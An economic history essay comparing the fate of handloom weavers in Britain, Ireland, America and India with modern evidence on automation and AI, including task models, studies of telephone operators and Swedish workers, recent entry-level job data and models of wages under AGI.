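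In Britain, it was mainly outworkers who suffered. American outworkers probably fared better because they depended less on weaving. In Lancashire, a whole family often lived by the loom. Many American outworkers belonged to farm households and wove for extra money, so a cut in the piece rate cost them only part of their income, and they could stop weaving without losing their home. Cheap land also gave young people an alternative to learning the trade.

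If this is right, full-time weavers in American towns should have behaved more like British ones, and some did. Handloom weavers in the Kensington district of Philadelphia, many of them Irish immigrants, had little to live on apart from weaving. In 1842 and 1843 they went on strike against wage cuts and fought the authorities in the streets.

Most white men in the United States could vote by the 1830s, which may also have made protest less likely. But the effect of the vote is hard to separate from that of land, since families with farms usually had the vote too. Kensington is slight evidence against the vote having this effect, because it did not prevent unrest there.

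### Handloom weavers in India

India had exported cotton cloth to Britain long before Lancashire could match it. In the early eighteenth century Parliament restricted these imports and then tried to ban people from wearing printed Indian cottons. A hundred years later the trade had reversed, with British mills selling first yarn and then cloth to India. The colonial government gave Indian producers no protection.

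Even so, the Indian census of 1901 recorded 5.8 million handloom weavers, compared with 350,000 workers in mechanised mills, according to *Connections* (1994), a presidential address to the American Historical Association. At about that time, handlooms supplied 23 per cent of the cotton cloth that Indians bought, Indian mills 11 per cent and imports 66 per cent. Census totals can include people who wove for only part of the year, but hand weaving had clearly survived on a scale unknown in Britain.

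Historians disagree about how many other weavers lost their work. As early as 1823, Henry St. George Tucker of the East India Company wrote that British competition had turned India from a manufacturing country into an agricultural one. Indian nationalists later took the same view. *Connections* largely supports it, describing weavers and spinners whom poverty drove into farm labour, and others who kept their looms only by cutting prices until their families were destitute. But historians such as Tirthankar Roy, Konrad Specker and Peter Harnetty found dynamism in Indian weaving, according to Haynes (2008) in *The Labour Process in the Bombay Handloom Industry, 1880–1940*.

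The market shares cannot settle this, because cheaper cloth and a growing population increased the amount people bought. If handlooms had once supplied the whole home market, their output by 1901 was

hand-woven output = 0.23 × growth of the market

as a share of what it had been. If Indians were buying twice as much cloth as before, hand-woven output had fallen by 54 per cent. If they were buying a little over four times as much, it had not fallen at all. Estimates of displacement therefore depend heavily on how much cloth Indians used in about 1800, which is uncertain. Weavers who had produced for export also lost those markets.

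Treating spinners and weavers separately resolves part of the disagreement. *Connections* finds that hand spinning for sale virtually disappeared during the nineteenth century, leaving many women, especially widows, without an income they could earn at home. Each weaver had needed several spinners, so India could lose a large share of its textile jobs even if most of its weavers kept working. The cheap mill yarn that put spinners out of work also lowered weavers' costs, which helped them compete with imported cloth.

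Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, accepts that textile employment fell and simulates what would have happened without foreign trade or without the new technology. He concludes that technology contributed more to the fall. If so, a tariff on British cloth would have saved fewer jobs than the nationalists hoped, because mills in India would have displaced many of the same people. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how buyers and workers respond to prices, but it is plausible given what happened to hand spinners elsewhere.

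Many Indian weavers survived by making coarse cloth cheaply for local buyers, and others by making fine specialities that wealthy Indians still wanted. Haynes describes some moving from Telangana and the eastern United Provinces to the weaving towns of western India, where they worked for wages in workshops. Weavers also adopted better hand tools, such as the fly-shuttle, and Nagar finds that output per worker in the handloom sector grew substantially in the early twentieth century. Lancashire cotton weavers, by contrast, had taken up the fly-shuttle before the power loom existed, so they had no similar improvement left to make when it arrived.

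The weavers Haynes studied in Bombay Presidency between 1880 and 1940 rarely protested together. Merchants and workshop owners kept them dependent through loans, favours and caste loyalties. Weavers resisted in smaller ways that made strict discipline impossible. In southern India, employers complained of weavers who put fewer threads into the cloth than they should or left without repaying an advance. Larger protests came only in the late 1930s, at Sholapur, and even there many weavers had ties to the owners that limited how far they would go. Some Lancashire weavers had similar debts, but weavers there still organised strikes and petitions.

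### Which conditions made the difference?

The table compares the four groups with the cotton weavers of Lancashire.

| | Outside work | Land | Products that lasted | Pay before the machine spread | Political rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancashire cotton weavers | Mills, mainly for women and the young | A minority had small farms | Fine and fancy cloth | High, then falling | Few could vote |
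| British hand spinners | Few mill jobs, usually far away | Little | Finer yarn, briefly | Low | No vote for women |
| Ulster linen weavers | Emigration, British mills | Many had small farms | Fine linen | Very low | Few could vote |
| American outworkers | Farming | Many had farms | Varied with the market | Unclear | Most white men could vote |
| Indian cotton weavers | Mostly farm labour | Varied | Local coarse cloth and fine specialities | Very low | Colonial rule |

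The best-supported finding is that the kind of cloth weavers made affected how long they kept their work. Weavers of fine or unusual cloth lasted longer in Lancashire, Ulster and India, and the contrast between northern and southern Ireland also supports this. Coarse hand-woven cloth survived in India too, where weavers knew local tastes and charged very little, so a product did not have to be difficult to make to last.

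Low pay also slowed the adoption of machines in Ulster linen, Belfast muslin and Indian cotton. Symons thought that only starvation wages kept plain Lancashire fabrics on the handloom. This is the converse of Allen's argument that high pay made the power loom worth developing. But low pay could not protect hand spinners from a machine a hundred times as productive as they were. Where it did preserve jobs, it often kept people in poverty, so the number of workers who stayed in a trade is a poor measure of how well they did.

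Ulster is the only case that shows pay rising because hand workers became scarce. The timing is convincing, and a manufacturer of the period gave the same explanation. But a famine caused the scarcity, and no other case shows whether a gentler fall in the number of workers would also have raised pay.

Land seems to have had opposite effects in America and Ulster, the two places where it mattered most. In America, a farm probably let a family give up weaving when the pay was poor. In Ulster, a small plot let a family keep weaving for less than it cost to live, which helped employers keep rates down. The size of the farm may explain the difference, since a few acres of potatoes could not support a family that stopped weaving. This is only a reasonable guess, because there are just two cases and little direct evidence from America.

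The comparisons are least useful for judging the effect of political rights. American outworkers were the only group in which most of the men could vote, but they also had the best alternatives to weaving. Indian weavers had almost no political power and survived in the largest numbers, but mainly because they were willing to work for so little.

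## Does the record support models in which displaced workers move to new work?

The record supports these models for the weavers' children much better than for the weavers themselves. The cotton industry eventually created more jobs than hand weaving lost, but mostly for people who were young when they started. Modern studies of telephone operators and of Swedish workers find a milder version of the same pattern. By contrast, early evidence on AI suggests that young people looking for a first job are losing most, though nobody has shown how much of this AI has caused.

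### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out a widely used model of automation in papers published in 2018 and 2019. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. When a machine takes over a task, it displaces the people who did it, and a smaller share of the income from production goes to labour.

Automation also makes goods cheaper, which can create jobs. Customers may buy so much more that the industry hires extra people for the tasks machines cannot do. They may also spend what they save on other goods, so the makers of those goods hire more people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, such as maintaining railway engines in the 1840s, and these tasks raise labour's share again.

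A simple identity shows how these effects combine:

average pay = labour's share of income × output per worker

The table applies it to an invented economy in which people receive 80 per cent of income before machines take over some of their work.

| | Output per worker | Labour's share | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| The machine saves a little | 105 | 70% | 73.5 |
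| The machine saves a lot | 130 | 70% | 91 |
| The machine saves a little, and new tasks restore labour's share | 105 | 80% | 84 |

In the second row, output per worker rises by 5 per cent and pay falls by 8 per cent. Output per worker would have to rise by 14 per cent to keep pay where it was. If employers could not cut pay, they would hire fewer people.

This can happen because employers decide whether to hire by looking at how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal product of labour. A mill that needs ten attendants may produce a lot per worker (its average product), yet an eleventh would add almost nothing. Many economic models rule out this possibility by assuming that average and marginal product rise in proportion. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation widens the gap between them.

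They add that even when technology raises the demand for labour, employers may keep most of the gain if workers can neither vote nor bargain together.

### What the model explains about the weavers

The model accounts well for the weavers' good years. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours. It took 2,000 hours on Crompton's mule in 1780 and 300 on power-assisted mules by about 1795, according to figures Acemoglu and Johnson take from the historian Stanley Chapman. Machines displaced the hand spinners, but cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers, whose work nobody had yet automated. Acemoglu and Johnson call the experience with spinning "relatively positive". That is fair for Lancashire, where a former spinner could take up the loom, but not for the many parishes elsewhere that lost spinning and gained nothing in return.

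The power loom did much less to replace the work that weavers lost. In Guest's comparison of 1823, a mill worker made about three and a half times as much cloth as a good hand weaver, so cloth sales had to grow by the same factor to employ as many weavers. Cheaper weaving could not have increased sales by that much. Weaving accounted for at most 90 of the 279 pence that a piece of printer's cloth cost before 1815, so even free weaving would have lowered the price by no more than 32 per cent. Sales would then have risen enough only if the elasticity of demand was above 3. The market for cotton did grow very quickly, but largely because of cheaper yarn and new customers abroad.

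New tasks came too late to replace the work that weavers had lost. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that these tasks became common only after about 1850, once railways and heavy industry needed people for design, repair and clerical work. A weaver who was thirty in 1820 would have been sixty by then. Acemoglu and Johnson also quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues, who accept that machinery eventually raised wages but note that by many estimates this took longer than an average working life.

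They also suggest that the weavers' distress helped change the economist David Ricardo's mind about machinery. In 1819 he told the Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, and in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* withdrawing that view. The timing is suggestive, but no one has found a statement from Ricardo that connects his change of mind to the weavers.

The task model works less well for the fall in pay before 1820. Average weekly pay in cotton, across factory workers and handloom weavers together, fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 108 in 1820, while output per worker was rising. The main cause in those years was an overcrowded trade, which the model does little to explain because it mainly describes the demand for labour. The pattern resembles the second row of the table, and a 2026 summary of the article, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What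 can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, instead attributes the collapse in weavers' wages between 1800 and 1820 to the spread of the power loom.

### What the model leaves out

After 1820 the cotton industry created many jobs. The table combines Wood's two series. The factory figure for 1833 is approximate and comes from the MIT summary, which shows that factory workers began to outnumber handloom weavers around then.

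| | Factory workers | Handloom weavers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 90,000 | 184,000 | 274,000 |
| 1820 | 126,000 | 240,000 | 366,000 |
| 1833 | about 210,000 | 213,000 | about 420,000 |

Between 1820 and 1833, factories added about three times as many jobs as handloom weaving lost. If employers had treated all workers as interchangeable, weavers would have moved until hand weaving paid about as much as similar work elsewhere. Instead, hand weavers' pay fell by another quarter between 1820 and 1830, while factory workers' real wages changed little.

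Other workers' pay also suggests that the weavers' main problem was getting into other jobs. Estimates of the rise in average real wages in Britain between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 per cent, depending on the wages and prices used. Builders' helpers earned more in the 1820s than in the 1800s. A general shortage of work should have held down these wages too.

To explain what happened to the weavers, the model must therefore include the cost of moving to new work and treat workers of different ages and sexes separately. A thousand new factory jobs for women and the young could do nothing for a weaver of fifty. The model must also include families, because a household could adjust by sending a daughter to the mill while her father stayed at the loom. Total employment figures would make this look like a successful move to new work.

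These additions mean that a recovery in total employment is weak evidence about what happened to the people a machine displaced. They do not contradict Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose model was never meant to follow individuals.

The condition about power is harder to test. Ulster's linen weavers had few political rights, yet their pay rose when emigration made labour scarce, so workers can gain without much power when that happens. Power probably matters more where labour is plentiful, as it was in Lancashire.

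### The skills of the new weavers

Acemoglu and Johnson describe the move to the power loom as "deskilling", in which less skilled women and children replaced experienced men. The economist James Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, gives reasons to think the new job required substantial skills of its own. He studied coarse cotton weaving in the United States, where a weaver in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth an hour as one in 1802. The later weaver minded seven or eight power looms instead of working one handloom, so each power loom made a little over three times as much cloth an hour as a handloom.

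How much cloth a power loom made depended on how often it stopped. When the yarn in the shuttle ran out or a thread broke, the loom stood still until the weaver dealt with it. In a simplified form of Bessen's model,

share of time running = R ÷ (R + S)

where R is the average time a loom runs between stops and S is the average length of a stop, including any time the loom waits for the weaver to finish with another one. New weavers might keep their looms running only 20 per cent of the time, which means four minutes stopped for every minute of weaving. At 75 per cent, the stop is down to 20 seconds, and the same loom makes nearly four times as much cloth. Experienced weavers worked faster, made fewer mistakes and noticed faults before they ruined the cloth. They could also mind more looms, because each loom spent less time waiting for them.

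Bessen calculates that the major inventions saved only modest amounts of labour relative to capital when mills first adopted them. Much of the later saving came from what weavers learned on the job, and mills invested more in this learning when wages and prices made it worthwhile.

This is good evidence that automation can leave people with skilled work. It is weaker evidence for new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, since hand weavers had also mended threads and changed shuttles, although minding several machines at once was new. The skill also did not quickly raise pay in Britain, where cotton factory workers' real wages rose little between about 1820 and 1850.

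Bessen's findings also help explain why the mills did little for older hand weavers. A man who had spent thirty years at the handloom knew cloth, but he had to learn to keep several power looms running. If the mill paid by the piece, he would have earned very little in his first weeks. He also had fewer years left to use the new skill than a girl of fifteen, who had to learn it too but had decades of work ahead of her.

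### Telephone operators in the United States

The best modern test of whether displaced workers fare differently from newcomers comes from telephone exchanges. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years, AT&T replaced most local operators with mechanical switches in exchanges serving more than half of the national network.

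In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) use the fact that cities switched from telephone operators to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939. The study covers 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual women from one census to the next, using family trees to trace those who changed their names when they married. They compared operators with similar working women in the same neighbourhood, and then compared cities that had switched with those that had not.

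Operators whose exchange had changed over were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to be operators ten years later. Those over 25 lost most. They were about 7 points less likely to have any job, which accounts for more than half of the operating jobs this age group lost. The women who kept working were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than those of comparable operators elsewhere. A government survey published in 1933 found that 51 of 78 displaced operators had jobs a year later, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

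Young women who reached working age after the change did better. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent, yet the share of young women in work did not measurably change. More of them became secretaries, typists and restaurant workers. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as new work of the kind Acemoglu and Restrepo describe.

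The estimated change in newcomers' employment is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is wide enough that they could have lost nearly as many jobs as disappeared from the switchboards. The youngest, aged 16 to 20, also moved towards lower-paid work, especially in restaurants. Recovery was weaker during the Depression and in cities that depended on manufacturing. East Lancashire in 1826 had both disadvantages, a deep slump and few employers outside textiles.

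The shock in the study was also small. Operators held about 2 per cent of young women's jobs, while weavers made up about 40 per cent of the population in parts of Lancashire. A city can find other work for its operators much more easily than such a district can for its weavers.

### Swedish workers in declining occupations

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, studied a much wider range of jobs among Swedish workers who were of prime working age from the mid-1980s to the mid-2010s. They used American employment records to identify occupations that shrank by at least a quarter over that time. They followed workers in these occupations until 2013 and compared them with others of the same sex, age, education, income and region.

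Workers in declining occupations earned about 5 per cent less over the whole period than similar workers elsewhere, and only about 2 per cent less than those who had started in similar occupations and industries. Many of them changed occupation, which evidently protected most of their income. Unemployment accounts for about a third of the working time they lost, and retraining for just under a tenth. Some middle-aged workers retired slightly early.

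The weavers' losses were much larger. If earnings fell steadily between the dates in Wood's series, a weaver who stayed at the loom from 1806 to 1830 earned 44 per cent less in total than he would have at his 1806 pay. If his starting pay was instead the 190 pence that Allen's figures allow for plain cloth, he lost 37 per cent.

Swedish workers who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost more than the average, 8 to 11 per cent. In a simple model where anyone can change jobs freely, the best workers should lose most, because an outstanding typist is unlikely to become an equally outstanding cashier, while a poor typist has little to lose. Edin and colleagues conclude that changing jobs must be easier for able people, perhaps because they find new work faster. Chapman's remark that the most alert weavers left first fits this explanation.

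Sweden's strong unions and large public retraining programmes may have kept its workers' losses unusually small. Edin and colleagues' less precise estimates for the United States show similarly modest losses, which suggests that institutions were not the only reason. In both countries, the occupations also declined slowly, and average incomes were rising.

### Fewer first jobs since 2022

Acemoglu and Johnson expect the effect of AI to depend on how companies use it. If companies use it mainly to replace workers and monitor those who remain, workers could do as badly as in the early nineteenth century, or worse. If companies use it to give people better information for solving problems, or to create new tasks, workers are more likely to share the gains. Acemoglu and Johnson think governments, companies and workers can influence this choice.

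*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence so far. It uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. It finds no widespread job loss up to June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment had grown by about 4 per cent since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

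Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (89/110 = 0.81). Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

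Employers have mainly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. The falls in employment are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has been flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. One would expect this difference from the task model, although the classification relies on how people use one company's model, Anthropic's Claude.

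Other causes could explain part of the gap. It shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for education, and some differences between the two groups of occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Rising interest rates could also have contributed, because companies hire less when borrowing is expensive. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same researchers, argues that interest rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is a good argument against interest rates as the main cause but does not prove that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates.

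A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study the labour market, also finds a shortfall in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes the report's estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–19 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" and that employers never hired them.

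The fall of 700,000 is firmer than the 1.5 million, which depends on the trend. That shortfall is about 4.5 per cent of white-collar jobs, and it would disappear if the trend rate of annual growth had been about two-thirds of a percentage point lower after 2019 than before. The researchers mention interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring as other possible causes. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the people concerned are out of work, since some may be among the 4.4 million with other jobs.

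### Call-centre jobs

Chatbots can now answer many customers' questions, so call centres are an obvious place to look for displacement. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that global call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has now fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, after no such falls between 2009 and the start of this decline. Call centres had long been a dependable way into formal office work in poorer and middle-income countries, so the decline could leave young people there with fewer first jobs.

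A headcount of call-centre workers does not show whether AI caused their numbers to fall or what happened to those who left. To establish the cause, researchers would need to make a comparison with countries where companies adopted AI more slowly. Former call-centre workers who look for other customer service or office work may have the same trouble as the plain weavers who moved into linen and silk, where many other displaced workers had also gone.

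Employment has also kept growing in some of the places where one would expect AI to reduce it first. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is helping the overseas industry grow. The Philippine figure includes many jobs outside call centres, so it can rise while call-centre work shrinks worldwide. Companies may also be moving work from rich countries to cheaper ones, as Glasgow manufacturers did when they sent yarn to weavers around Belfast. If so, employment in the Philippines could grow even as it declines worldwide, and that growth may not last.

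### Why newcomers lose first this time

When hand weaving declined, the young did best at finding other work and the old lost most, whereas in the ADP records the young have lost ground and experienced workers have kept their jobs. Much of this difference comes from how employers pay people. A manufacturer who gave out yarn could cut the piece rate and let anyone who accepted it go on weaving, so pay fell while the number of weavers stayed high. A modern company decides how many people to employ and seldom cuts their salaries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay in exposed jobs has hardly changed, though their measure leaves out bonuses and shares. The easiest way for such a company to use less labour is to leave vacancies unfilled.

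Experience also helps workers more now than it helped the handloom weavers. Cotton mills preferred people who had started as children, and a lifetime at the handloom counted for little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at the written, standardised knowledge that people learn in college, and worse at what they learn through practice. Employment has fallen for young workers in jobs that depend on college knowledge and grown for experienced workers in jobs that depend on practice. Experience will protect these workers only as long as AI remains worse at practical judgement.

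It could also create a shortage of experienced people. Mills put up with novices whose looms stood idle most of the day, because those novices eventually became good weavers. If AI does the routine work that used to justify hiring a beginner, a company has less reason to pay for the learning. The Burning Glass report finds that in industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of vacancies was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed.

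The telephone study gives some reason to hope that young people will find other work, but the evidence so far is mixed. Young workers' employment has grown in occupations less exposed to AI. Across all occupations in the ADP firms, however, it was about 2 per cent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, while employment had grown in every older age group.

### How much time do workers have?

How fast an occupation shrinks largely determines who has to move. If people work for forty years, as in the earlier estimates for weavers, retirement alone can shrink an occupation by about 2.5 per cent a year. If it shrinks faster than that, some people must leave mid-career. The table compares the rates.

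| | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| British cotton handloom weavers, 1830–45 | 75% | 8.8% |
| Declining occupations in Sweden, compared with others, 1985–2013 | 18–33% | 0.7–1.4% |
| American white-collar jobs since April 2023 | about 2% | 0.6% |
| Call-centre workers worldwide since December 2023 | 5.3% | about 2% |

The Swedish occupations shrank slowly enough for most of the decline to come through retirement and reduced hiring, which probably explains much of why the losses were small. The white-collar and call-centre declines are also still below 2.5 per cent a year. Hand weaving shrank far faster once its decline began, although weavers had long warning before then. A weaver who was twenty when Horrocks patented his loom in 1803 was fifty by the time power looms could weave about as much as all the handlooms together.

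AI has improved much faster than the power loom did. Early power looms took about seventeen years to go from half the speed of a good hand weaver to the same speed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a software engineering test on which the best AI systems solved 4.4 per cent of the problems in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024. They also cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers report using generative AI. A mill owner had to put up a building and spend about £45 a loom, while an office can start using AI on the computers it already has.

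A technology can improve quickly without displacing workers quickly. Mechanical telephone switches existed in the 1880s, but Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, find that AT&T took nearly a century to finish replacing its operators. The small falls in the table, four years after ChatGPT appeared, suggest that companies are also taking time to reorganise around AI. But a slow national change can still be sudden for the people affected. When AT&T automated a city's exchange, the operators' jobs there disappeared almost at once.

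Suppose that AI reduced the number of jobs in an occupation by 2 per cent a year. After ten years 82 per cent of the jobs would remain, but only 75 per cent of the original workers would still be of working age, so nobody would have to leave and employers would hire a few newcomers. At 10 per cent a year, only 35 per cent of the jobs would remain, and even if employers hired nobody, 40 per cent of the original workers would need other work within the decade. Hand weaving families had a generation to move to other work, mostly through their children. At the faster rate, adults would have to change occupation themselves, and they would need jobs that AI could not also do.

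## What happens to wages when machines can do the alternative jobs too?

If machines can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to, the cost of the machines limits what people can earn in any of them. People could still find work, but it might pay too little to live on. How far wages fell would depend mainly on how scarce computing power remained, how much work people still wanted done by other people, and the prices of food, housing and energy. The handloom weavers' record shows how such a limit worked in one trade, but not how it would work across a whole economy, because builders, miners and mill workers continued to earn more than the weavers did.

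### Ricardo's second thoughts

In 1821, Ricardo explained in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* why he no longer thought that machinery always helped workers. He had assumed that an employer who needed fewer people in one trade would hire them in another. If machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings and customers bought only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. But he had reasoned that their employer would still have the money that used to pay them, and would use it to make something else.

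Ricardo now saw that the employer might have spent that money on the machine. He imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, leaving a £2,000 profit. One year the capitalist sets half the workers to build a machine. By the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000 profit, only £5,500 is left for wages. He is as rich as before, but he can employ less than half as many people.

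Ricardo still opposed discouraging machinery. He thought that inventions usually came gradually, that cheaper goods would help capitalists save and eventually hire more people, and that a country without machines would lose its capital to countries that had them. He also thought that capital that stayed at home would always employ someone, because machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men".

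The economist J. R. McCulloch, an admirer of Ricardo's, was dismayed and wrote in June 1821 that machines made goods cheaper and so had to benefit every class. Ricardo replied that cheap goods help people only if they have an income to buy them with. In a letter of 30 June (*The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 8*), he also wrote that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labour", and nobody could consume anything unless they could buy or hire a machine. Twelve days earlier he had told McCulloch that steam engines would harm no class if they came ready-made from God and worked without human help. The two remarks are compatible only if everyone has a share in the engines.

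Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the weavers' distress helped to change Ricardo's mind, but this is an inference. Their best argument is that he had rejected similar reasoning from the writer John Barton in 1817, so something that happened later probably persuaded him. But Ricardo's chapter does not mention the handloom weavers, and his example fits them poorly because the machine in it reduces the total quantity of goods, whereas the output of cotton cloth was growing fast. His remark in the same chapter that machinery and labour are "in constant competition", and that employers often have no use for a machine until wages rise, fits the weavers better.

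### The wage ceiling

An employer who can use either a person or a machine compares what each costs for the same amount of work. Suppose a person earns w a week and produces q units, so that each unit costs w/q. Let m be the full cost of a unit made by machine, including power, repairs, supervision and a return on the purchase price. The person is worth hiring only if w/q is no more than m, or

w ≤ q × m

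The right-hand side is the wage ceiling. Pay can stay above it for a while, because machines take time to build and employers take time to trust them, but not for long once competitors can use the machines and charge less.

Pay can also be well below the ceiling if many people compete for the work. If another job pays more than the ceiling, people who can get it will leave.

Plain cotton weaving in 1833 gives a rough check on the wage ceiling set by the power loom. On the estimate used earlier to judge Fielden's minimum wage, weaving a piece by power cost 25 to 30 pence. A hand weaver who made two pieces a week could therefore earn at most 50 to 60 pence, and a fast one who made 2.8 pieces could earn at most 70 to 84. The Oldham record gives actual earnings of 54 pence. Slower weavers seem to have earned about as much as competition from the mills allowed. Fast weavers probably earned less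 than their ceiling, because so many neighbours would have taken their work. The ceiling is therefore a good explanation of why pay did not recover in the 1830s, but a poor one for the collapse before 1820, when there were few power looms.

### When other work gets cheaper too

A hypothetical translator finishes 20 documents a week at £50 each and earns £1,000. A machine can do the same work for £100 a document, so the ceiling on the translator's weekly earnings is £2,000 and has no effect yet. The machine's cost then falls by 20 per cent a year. The translator could instead take a job that pays £700 a week.

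In the first version of the example, machines can never do the translator's alternative job. In the second, they can, and their cost puts a ceiling on its pay that starts at £2,800 and also falls by 20 per cent a year. The translator always takes whichever job pays more.

| Year | Ceiling in translation | Pay if other work stays at £700 | Ceiling in other work | Pay if that ceiling falls too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
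| 0 | £2,000 | £1,000 | £2,800 | £1,000 |
| 4 | £819 | £819 | £1,147 | £819 |
| 5 | £655 | £700 | £918 | £700 |
| 6 | £524 | £700 | £734 | £700 |
| 8 | £336 | £700 | £470 | £470 |
| 10 | £215 | £700 | £301 | £301 |

The translator's pay is the same in both versions for the first six years. If pay in other jobs holds steady, the translator never loses more than 30 per cent. If the ceiling on pay in the other job also falls, changing jobs delays the deeper losses by only a couple of years, and by year 9 pay is down to £376 a week. Someone who needs £400 a week to live on could not get by on that, even working full time.

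The example is too optimistic in one respect, because if thousands of translators moved to the other job together, its pay would fall before any machine could do it. Pay in linen and silk weaving fell this way when displaced weavers crowded into those trades.

It may be too harsh in another, because cheap machines also make goods cheaper. Suppose the translator spends 40 per cent of the budget on goods that become 20 per cent cheaper each year, and the rest on housing, food and energy at steady prices. The translator's £301 in year 10 then buys as much as £468 did at the start, and pay does not drop below the cost of living until year 11. In general, the ceiling falls in real terms only if the machine's cost falls faster than the prices of what the worker buys. The power loom made cloth cheaper, but weavers spent most of their money on food, rent and fuel.

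The weavers' record supports the first version of the example, except that most weavers could not get the equivalent of the £700 job, such as work for builders. Jobs like that existed throughout, and no evidence from the period shows what happens when they disappear too.

### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh study this case for a whole economy in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task people can. Their model, like Acemoglu and Restrepo's, divides work into tasks. They rank these tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one, and machines take over harder tasks as computing improves. The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one is of little use without doing more of the rest.

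This dependence can make people valuable. When there is plenty of capital for the automated tasks, the remaining human tasks hold back production, and employers pay well for them. Let Φ be the share of tasks machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the number of workers, with a unit of capital doing as much of an automated task as one worker. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

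K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

With ten units of capital per worker, the condition holds until machines can do 91 per cent of tasks. Beyond that, there are more workers than are needed for the tasks only people can do. Some have to do work that machines also do, and everyone's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. The drop can be abrupt. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise until machines can do about four-fifths of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before machines can do 91 per cent of tasks.

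With more capital, machines can take over a larger share of tasks before this happens, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If some harder tasks always remain for people, Korinek and Suh's formulas and illustrative numbers give these long-run results.

| Share of the remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth of wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
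| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | Wages collapse, then stagnate |

Moderately fast automation raises wages faster than slow automation, but very fast automation eliminates the gain. The 18 per cent limit is the rate at which capital grows in the model, which is far above anything in economic history because Korinek and Suh assume very productive machines. The table therefore illustrates how the pace of automation and the growth of capital affect wages, and is not a forecast.

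In Korinek and Suh's model, if machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and collapse before the 20 years are up. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. With the model's starting values, the wage ends up 64 per cent lower than it began. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. In that case, wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

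If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, as well as labour and ordinary capital, wages eventually fall even when some tasks always remain for people. In a simulation where the fixed resource receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years. If machines also automate research, faster discovery can raise wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh do not model the two effects together, although they expect both to matter.

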